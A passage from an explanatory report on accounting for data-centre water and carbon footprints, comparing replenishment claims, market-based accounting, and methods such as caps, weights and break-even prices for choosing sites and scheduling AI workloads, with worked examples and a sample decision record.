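Projects often fail these tests. A landowner may sell credits for protecting a forest that nobody planned to cut down, or the forest may burn ten years later. The GHG Protocol therefore keeps offsets out of the three scopes and has companies list them separately. Renewable certificates do not have to pass a test of additionality, yet they lower the market-based scope 2 figure. The *Scope 2 Technical Working Group Progress Update* argues that market-based claims should rest on actions that measurably help clean up the grid.

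A replenishment project must pass the same tests and several more. Its water must reach the basin the data centre draws on, upstream of the people who lost water, when they need it and at a quality they can use. A wetland that holds back floodwater in January does little for a town that runs short of water in August, unless the floodwater sinks into an aquifer the town can pump in summer.

Company-wide percentages hide whether projects meet these conditions. In the invented company below, projects replenish 120 per cent of consumption.

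| Basin | Consumed (million litres) | Replenished (million litres) | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 500 | 100 | −400 |
| Wet | 500 | 1,100 | +600 |
| Company total | 1,000 | 1,200 | +200 |

The company is "water positive", but the dry basin still loses 400 million litres. Cheap projects may also be easier to find in wet basins, so a target for the total could steer money away from where water is scarcest.

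In 2023 Google said that it counted replenishment only from active projects with confirmed benefits, in watersheds its operations rely on. But it measured its target as a global average and let the extra volume vary by location. *Investing in a water-secure future for all* (Varghese, 2026) still describes the goal as replenishing more than Google consumes "on average". Meta's higher target for stressed areas partly addresses the problem with averaging, although an area can contain several basins.

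Replenishment can cancel consumption within a single basin. If a data centre evaporates 10 million litres in August, its operator can offset this by paying an upstream farmer to leave unplanted a field whose crops would have consumed 10 million litres that month. The river then has as much water as before. The local town may still run short on the hottest days, because extra water upstream does not increase the capacity of its treatment plant or pipes.

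Projects in other basins can still be worth paying for. A restored wetland in Oregon helps people and wildlife there, and a company with large profits may do more good by funding one than by saving a little water at its own site in Arizona. But the company should describe the wetland as a benefit to Oregon, not as a reduction in its Arizona water use.

### Can a wind contract lower off-site water?

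Wind turbines use almost no water, so a company that counts its electricity as wind power could argue that its off-site water use is close to zero. Li and colleagues allow for a market-based figure like this but give no rules for calculating it, and the working group for Software Water Intensity has not settled how to treat electricity. The GHG Protocol's scope 2 guidance covers only greenhouse gases, so a company that applied market-based accounting to water would be using a rule written for carbon.

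The rule transfers badly. For example, a data centre in Arizona might use 100 million kilowatt-hours a year while its operator buys the output of a new wind farm in Texas. At the regional averages used earlier, generating the data centre's electricity consumes about 496 million litres of water in and around Arizona. The wind farm saves about 129 million litres at power plants in Texas if it replaces an average mix of those plants. A market-based figure of zero would leave out all 496 million litres, nearly four times the saving, even though power plants supplying Arizona consumed as much water as before.

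The claim is more convincing when the wind farm is new, supplies the data centre's own grid at the hours it needs power, and replaces plants that evaporate water from the same river. Rules requiring hourly matching and deliverability would bring carbon accounts closer to these conditions. But a grid region usually covers many basins, so even a contract that meets both rules can save water in a basin other than the one affected.

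Companies using market-based water accounting would also have to apply its rule to every power source. Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* reports that Google's contracts total more than 35 gigawatts and include nuclear plants, which also consume water, as well as wind and solar farms. A company that bought certificates from a large dam would lower its carbon figure but raise its water figure, and it could not fairly count the first change and ignore the second.

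Meta's off-site water figure for 2023, 3.7 litres per kilowatt-hour, suggests that the company did not use a market-based calculation. Meta matches its electricity use with renewable energy each year, mostly wind and solar, so that method would have given a far lower figure.

### Gross figures first

Readers can judge a company's clean-power purchases and water replenishment projects for themselves if it first publishes how much electricity and water it used, then lists what it bought and funded. Alphabet's 2025 data include much of this information.

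| Line | Carbon (million tonnes CO2e) | Water (billion litres) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct emissions and water use | 0.09 | 55.6 withdrawn, 41.1 consumed |
| Purchased energy, at local grid averages | 15.1 | Not reported; probably 136 to 191 consumed |
| Supply chain and other indirect sources | 15.9 | Not reported |
| Purchased energy after power contracts | 2.8 | No agreed method |
| Savings and projects, listed but not subtracted | 58 avoided, by Google's estimate | 29 replenished |

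The last line shows why savings should be reported separately. The first three carbon lines total about 31 million tonnes, so subtracting the 58 million that Google says it avoided would give the company a footprint of minus 27 million. Google does not make that subtraction. It calculates avoided emissions against a scenario in which it took no action, and the estimate includes savings from efficient hardware and clean power that have already lowered other lines in the table.

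For carbon, one company-wide figure under each of the two methods is enough. Water needs a row for each basin, showing monthly withdrawal and consumption, the level of water stress, and the volume replenished in that basin alone. The Water Foundation also wants companies to publish their peak demand and both projected and actual use. Google already publishes consumption by site and a yearly summary of its replenishment projects, so it could build much of the basin table without new metering.

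## How can water and carbon be weighed against each other in one decision?

A company that has published its gross carbon and water figures still has to choose where to run its next workload, and the site that emits the least carbon may not use the least water. The table adds on-site water to the earlier comparison of four Microsoft locations, which used Li and colleagues' water figures and the EPA's regional carbon rates. All values are per kilowatt-hour of computing.

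| Location | Carbon (g CO2e) | On-site water (L) | Total water (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 430 | 0.25 | 1.9 |
| Iowa | 487 | 0.14 | 3.7 |
| Arizona | 398 | 1.63 | 7.5 |
| Washington | 331 | 0.95 | 11.9 |

A company choosing between sites can compare the two footprints and use its judgment, discard any site that is worse than another on both, cap one footprint and minimise the other, or combine the two into one number.

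### Using judgment

Someone with the authority to decide can weigh water against carbon by judgment, using only a figure for each with the same boundary. They can consider things no formula includes, such as a drought this year or a promise to a town. But they don't have to state how much extra water use they would accept to avoid a tonne of carbon emissions, so a company can prioritise cutting carbon in one case and saving water in the next without anyone noticing.

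It is also the easiest method to abuse, because a manager can choose a site first and then pick the figures that support it. Someone who prefers Washington to Arizona can quote only on-site water use, where Washington looks better, and leave out the water used by power plants.

### Discarding what is worse on both

Texas has lower carbon and lower total water than Iowa, so the company can drop Iowa without deciding how much either footprint matters. The only value judgment is that less of each is better and nothing else matters. The remaining three sites form a *Pareto front*, a set of options in which lowering one footprint means raising the other, so the company can't use this method to choose among them.

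The result depends on which sites and footprints are compared. Without Texas in the comparison, Iowa is no longer ruled out. Adding on-site water as a third criterion also keeps Iowa in, because it has the lowest on-site water figure. Adding criteria makes it less likely that one site is worse than another on all of them.

### Capping one footprint

A cap on water use needs a limit that comes from outside the decision, such as a water permit or a utility's spare capacity. Any use below the limit is acceptable and any use above it is not, however much carbon the extra water would save. This is reasonable for a treatment plant with a fixed daily capacity, but less so for a river, where the harm usually grows gradually with use.

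Small changes to a cap can change the choice. If the company caps total water at 7 litres and then minimises carbon, it picks Texas. If it raises the cap to 8 litres, it picks Arizona, which emits 32 grams less carbon but consumes 5.6 litres more water. If it caps only *on-site* water, at 1 litre, it picks Washington, which has the highest total water consumption of the four. An operator can also split a project into parts that each stay under the limit, or meet a yearly cap while drawing a lot of water in August.

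*Green-LLM* (2025), a method for distributing language-model requests among data centres, ranks its objectives in strict order so that nobody has to tune weights. The order is itself a strong value judgment. A company that puts carbon first would choose Washington even if doing so saved only one gram of carbon and used 10 more litres of water.

### Merging them with weights

Weights always produce a winner, and they put the value judgment in writing. Iglesias Blanco and colleagues took theirs from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which gives climate change about 21 per cent and water 8.5 per cent of the total across 16 environmental impacts. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.71 and 0.29:

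- Score = 100 × [1 − (0.71 × carbon ÷ highest carbon + 0.29 × water ÷ highest water)]

The "highest" values come from the worst European electricity zone at that moment, and the water is weighted for scarcity. Dividing by these values lets grams and litres be added together, but it also affects how much each footprint counts. Most European zones score close to zero for scarcity-weighted water on this scale, so water's actual share of the result can be well below 29 per cent. Iglesias Blanco and colleagues chose not to correct for this because a correction would depend on which zones were in the comparison.

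The scores depend partly on which sites are compared. If the formula is applied only to Texas and Washington, using plain litres, Texas scores 24 and Washington 16. Suppose a third site is added that emits as much carbon as Texas and consumes 40 litres. It scores 0, so nobody would choose it, but it raises the highest water value. This shrinks the water gap between Texas and Washington on the scale, and Washington now scores 37 and Texas 28. A company that can choose the comparison group can therefore change which site ranks first without changing the weights. Comparing every site with a fixed reference value would prevent this.

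### Texas or Washington?

Prices avoid the scaling problem, because a dollar value for each footprint does not depend on the other options. They also allow a useful test. The company doesn't have to know exactly what water is worth, only whether it is worth more or less than the value at which the choice flips:

- Break-even value of water = carbon gap × carbon price ÷ water gap

Computing in Washington consumes about 10 litres more water per kilowatt-hour than computing in Texas. Suppose its emissions are 0.3 kilograms lower. At a carbon price of $100 a tonne, that saving is worth 3 cents. Ten litres is a hundredth of a cubic metre, so the break-even value of water is $3 per cubic metre. The company should choose Texas if water is worth more than that, and Washington if it is worth less. Doubling the carbon price doubles the break-even value.

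Actual grid data move the answer in both directions.

| Basis for the comparison | Carbon saved in Washington (kg) | Extra water in Washington (L) | Break-even value of water ($ per m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative gap | 0.30 | 10 | 3.00 |
| State averages, 2024 | 0.35 | 10 | 3.49 |
| Regional grid averages, 2023 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Gas plants meet the extra demand in both places | 0.06 | −0.4 | None: Washington is better on both |

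At $2 per cubic metre, the company should choose Washington on state averages and Texas on regional ones, which are probably the better match.

The last row counts only the plants that would run *more* if the workload arrived. If these are gas plants emitting 490 grams per kilowatt-hour, the sites differ mainly in power usage effectiveness (PUE) and in how the gas plants are cooled. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (Talukder, Bin Rahim and colleagues, 2026) puts the water use of gas plants at 2.4 litres per kilowatt-hour in Texas and 1.74 in the Northwest. Total water is then 3.3 litres in Texas and 3.0 in Washington, and the conflict between water and carbon disappears. Gas may not meet the extra demand at every hour, so the true figures could lie anywhere between the last two rows. For this pair of sites, the choice of grid data matters at least as much as the value assigned to water.

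The weights of 0.71 and 0.29 also imply a price for water. With carbon at $100 a tonne, that price is $1.48 per cubic metre when two sites are compared and $0.44 when the third is added. The regional break-even price of $0.99 lies between the two, which is why adding the third site changed the top-ranked site.

#### With water stress included

A price per litre should be higher where water is scarcer. Microsoft's Washington site is at Quincy, in the high desert, and Wu and colleagues place it in a highly stressed basin. Suppose the stress ratio is 0.8 there, 0.4 throughout Texas, and 0.1 on the rivers that supply power plants in the north-west.

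Wu and colleagues' SCARF method weights all the water by the water stress at the data centre, which gives Washington 9.5 weighted litres and Texas 0.8. With regional carbon averages, the break-even value of water is $1.13 per weighted cubic metre. Weighting each volume by the stress where it is consumed lowers Washington's total to 1.9 weighted litres and raises the break-even value to about $9. Washington would then be the better choice at most plausible water values.

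The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.1, which may be too low. Talukder and colleagues traced the electricity used in several data-centre markets to the counties where power plants generate it, and found that water supplies there were under much more stress than those near the data centres. These markets include Dallas and Boardman, Oregon, which is on the same regional grid as Washington.

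### What joint scheduling has achieved

Software can make this choice for thousands of jobs at a time. *WaterWise* (Jiang, Basu Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheduler that sends each job to one of five Amazon cloud regions: Zurich, Oregon, Spain, Milan or Mumbai. It solves an *integer program*, an optimisation whose decisions are whole numbers, here 1 if a region gets the job and 0 if it doesn't. The program minimises a weighted sum of each job's carbon and water footprints, each divided by its value in the worst region, while keeping every region within its capacity and each job's delay within a set limit. If no solution meets every limit, the scheduler allows longer delays but penalises them.

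Jiang and colleagues tested the scheduler on 175 servers, using a ten-day record of more than 230,000 job arrivals at a Google cluster. With carbon and water weighted equally, it cut carbon by at least 21.9 per cent and scarcity-weighted water by at least 14.8 per cent, compared with running every job immediately in the region where the user submitted it. Jobs took 3 to 13 per cent longer on average, depending on the permitted delay.

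Changing the weights had less effect than one might expect. When jobs could take up to 50 per cent longer, a carbon weight of 30 per cent cut carbon by 25.2 per cent and water by 21.1 per cent. A carbon weight of 70 per cent cut carbon by 31.1 per cent and water by 13.6 per cent. Either setting improved on the baseline for both carbon and water, so a company that currently considers neither can start reducing both before it settles on the weights.

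These savings depend on the starting point. Moving jobs from Mumbai to Zurich saves a lot of carbon because Mumbai's grid is very carbon-intensive. A company that already runs most of its work on clean grids would save less. Jiang and colleagues also assumed a PUE of 1.2 everywhere and estimated on-site water from the weather. Attenni and colleagues report that such water estimates can differ substantially from the figures providers publish.

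Attenni and colleagues used the published figures instead, and added land use as a third footprint. They simulated two services for a week. One handled 100,000 short function calls a day at Microsoft sites in Sweden, Texas, Iowa and Virginia. The other ran 50,000 data-analysis jobs at Amazon sites in Virginia, California, Frankfurt, London and Stockholm. The baseline again ran each job where it originated. The table shows the changes from this baseline for a winter week in which the scheduler could move jobs between sites but not delay them.

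| What the scheduler minimised | Microsoft: carbon | Microsoft: water | Amazon: carbon | Amazon: water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon only | −91% | +129% | −52% | +88% |
| Water only | +43% | −56% | +4% | −34% |
| Carbon, water and land equally | +23% | −47% | +1% | −3% |

These figures come from the study's results tables. The 40 per cent rise in water quoted earlier comes from its text, which appears to swap the side effects of the carbon-only and water-only rules.

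In the Microsoft case, equal weights raised carbon by 23 per cent, probably because Sweden's low-carbon grid scored badly on both water and land, which together made up two-thirds of the weight. It therefore helps to check whether a new criterion in a weighted score duplicates an existing one. In the Amazon case, equal weights cut land use by 17 per cent but brought almost no improvement in carbon or water. Minimising water alone gave a much better trade-off, with a third less water for 4 per cent more carbon.

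With carbon and water weighted equally, delaying the Amazon jobs by up to four hours without moving them cut carbon by 2 per cent and water by 3 per cent. The savings are small, but they don't require moving any data.

Attenni and colleagues count every litre equally, which can increase water use where water is scarce. Talukder and colleagues simulated the largest US data-centre markets and compared schedulers that minimised total litres, litres weighted by local water stress, carbon, or stress-weighted litres and carbon together. When work could move between locations, minimising total litres often increased stress-weighted water use, because it sent work to places with efficient cooling but electricity from power plants in water-stressed areas. The joint scheduler cut both stress-weighted water use and carbon by up to 25 per cent. The simulation used perfect forecasts of weather, demand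 and grid conditions, so a real scheduler would save less.

Iglesias Blanco and colleagues have built their score into two working systems for European research computing. In one, they replayed 133,631 past jobs in a simulation and found that carbon fell by 42.8 per cent. In a first live deployment, for a neutrino-telescope project, computing work per unit of carbon rose by 49.5 per cent. The score leaves out on-site water, so using it could send work to a site that cools with scarce local water.

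### Spreading the burden between regions

These schedulers all minimise a total, and the lowest total may put most of the burden on one region. Hajiesmaili, Ren and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI* that operators should make fairness between regions a priority when they manage AI systems. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) present an algorithm for this in *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI via Geographical Load Balancing*. It minimises the energy bill plus penalties on the highest regional carbon footprint and the highest regional water footprint. They decided against simply equalising the regions' footprints, because an operator could do that by raising the lower ones.

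The simulation covered ten data centres in the United States, Europe and Asia over 18 days. Demand was based on power measurements of BLOOM, an open language model, scaled up to fill the sites. Each site had a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.1 and used cooling towers.

| Routing rule | Average carbon per region (t) | Highest carbon in a region (t) | Average water per region (m³) | Highest water in a region (m³) |
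|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest data centre | 112 | 143 | 1,447 | 2,091 |
| Lowest total carbon | 91 | 167 | 1,396 | 2,672 |
| Lowest total water | 103 | 224 | 1,244 | 2,010 |
| Fair routing | 106 | 139 | 1,449 | 1,928 |
| Fair routing with perfect foresight | 103 | 129 | 1,432 | 1,705 |

Compared with sending requests to the nearest data centre, minimising total carbon cut average carbon emissions by 19 per cent but raised water use in the worst-affected region by 28 per cent. Against the same baseline, fair routing cut water use in the worst-affected region by 8 per cent, average carbon emissions by 5 per cent and the energy bill by 20 per cent. The bill fell because the algorithm takes electricity prices into account. However, average carbon emissions were 17 per cent higher under fair routing than under the carbon-only rule.

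That trade-off is easier to defend for water than for carbon, because moving carbon emissions between regions does not protect the climate in either one. Li and colleagues use carbon as a rough indicator of local air and heat pollution from power plants. If local pollution is the concern, it would be better to measure that pollution directly and minimise total carbon emissions.

The method also depends on how the operator defines a region. Dividing the worst-affected region in two would roughly halve its figure without helping anyone who lives there. The formula allows a higher weight for a dry region, but the simulation used plain litres, so the "worst-affected" region was the one that consumed the most water, which may not be the one that suffered most. The penalties were $1,500 per tonne of carbon and $60 per cubic metre of water, which Li and colleagues say do not reflect real costs.

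### Would the savings hold in a live service?

A chatbot user expects an answer within seconds, so a distant data centre is useful only if it can respond in time. Topcu, Cim and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting the Carbon–SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving*, argue that earlier studies oversimplify how requests queue and how servers process them in batches. Their simulator uses measurements of real hardware. With three language models, the best scheduler cut carbon by up to 60 per cent compared with using each site in turn, and missed its response-time targets 3 per cent of the time on average. Response-time limits therefore don't rule out large carbon savings, but the study did not cover water.

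Laws and contracts may forbid a company from sending personal data abroad. When Li and colleagues ran a second test that limited each request to some of the sites, the fair-routing results barely changed. But a hospital that must keep its data in one country may have only one or two sites to choose from. Moving data also costs money. In Attenni and colleagues' Amazon case, transfers cost a median of about $1,450 under the carbon-only rule when each move required a fresh copy, compared with about $320 under equal weights.

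The most serious weakness is the use of average grid data, which can credit a scheduler with using hydropower when a gas plant met the extra demand. In the Texas and Washington example, switching from average to marginal data reversed the sign of the water gap. The percentages in these studies therefore describe changes in a company's reported footprint, and the actual effects on the atmosphere and rivers may be much smaller.

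### Recording the decision

A scheduler makes too many routing decisions for a responsible-AI review to examine each one, but the review can approve the scheduler's weights and caps, then check the results by region every few months. The choice of site for a data centre or a large training run should be recorded separately. *The Environmental Impact of AI Servers and Sustainable Solutions* (2026) estimates that a favourable US location can cut an AI data centre's water footprint by about 52 per cent, while an unfavourable one can raise it by more than 350 per cent.

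Suppose a developer must choose between Texas and Washington for a training run that needs 10 million kilowatt-hours of computing energy. A one-page record could look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Options considered | Texas and Washington; Iowa dropped because Texas is better on carbon and total water |
| Carbon, regional averages | Texas 4,300 tonnes; Washington 3,310 tonnes |
| On-site water | Texas 2.5 million litres; Washington 9.5 million litres |
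| Total water | Texas 19 million litres; Washington 119 million litres, mostly reservoir evaporation |
| Hard limit | Peak-day demand must fit within the local utility's spare capacity |
| Rule for sites that pass | Carbon at $100 a tonne, water at $2 per cubic metre |
| Result | Texas, because the break-even value of water is $0.99 |
| What would change it | State carbon averages, or evidence that gas plants would meet the extra demand |
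| Who set the values, and when | Named person; date before anyone calculated the site figures |
| Who bears the cost | Water users near the chosen site and its power plants; everyone, for the extra 990 tonnes of carbon |

The record combines three of the methods, using each where it fits best. Discarding Iowa requires no value judgment beyond the choice of which footprints to count. The utility's capacity is a physical limit, so the record treats it as a cap. The record then uses prices to choose among the remaining options, and readers who disagree with the $2 price can use the break-even value to check whether their own price would change the decision.

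The date matters because a project team that sets the price of water after seeing the table can pick a value that favors the site it wants. The team also has a financial interest in the outcome, so someone else should set the values, and the same values should apply to the next project. People who depend on the affected water should have a say in setting the values, and UNESCO's ethical impact assessment already provides for this.

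In this example, the reviewers' most useful next step would be to ask the grid operators which plants would supply the extra power. If gas plants would supply it in both places, choosing Washington would save about 640 tonnes of carbon and 4 million litres of water in total, but would take 7 million litres more from the local supply in Quincy. The choice would then depend on whether Quincy's utility could spare that much water.
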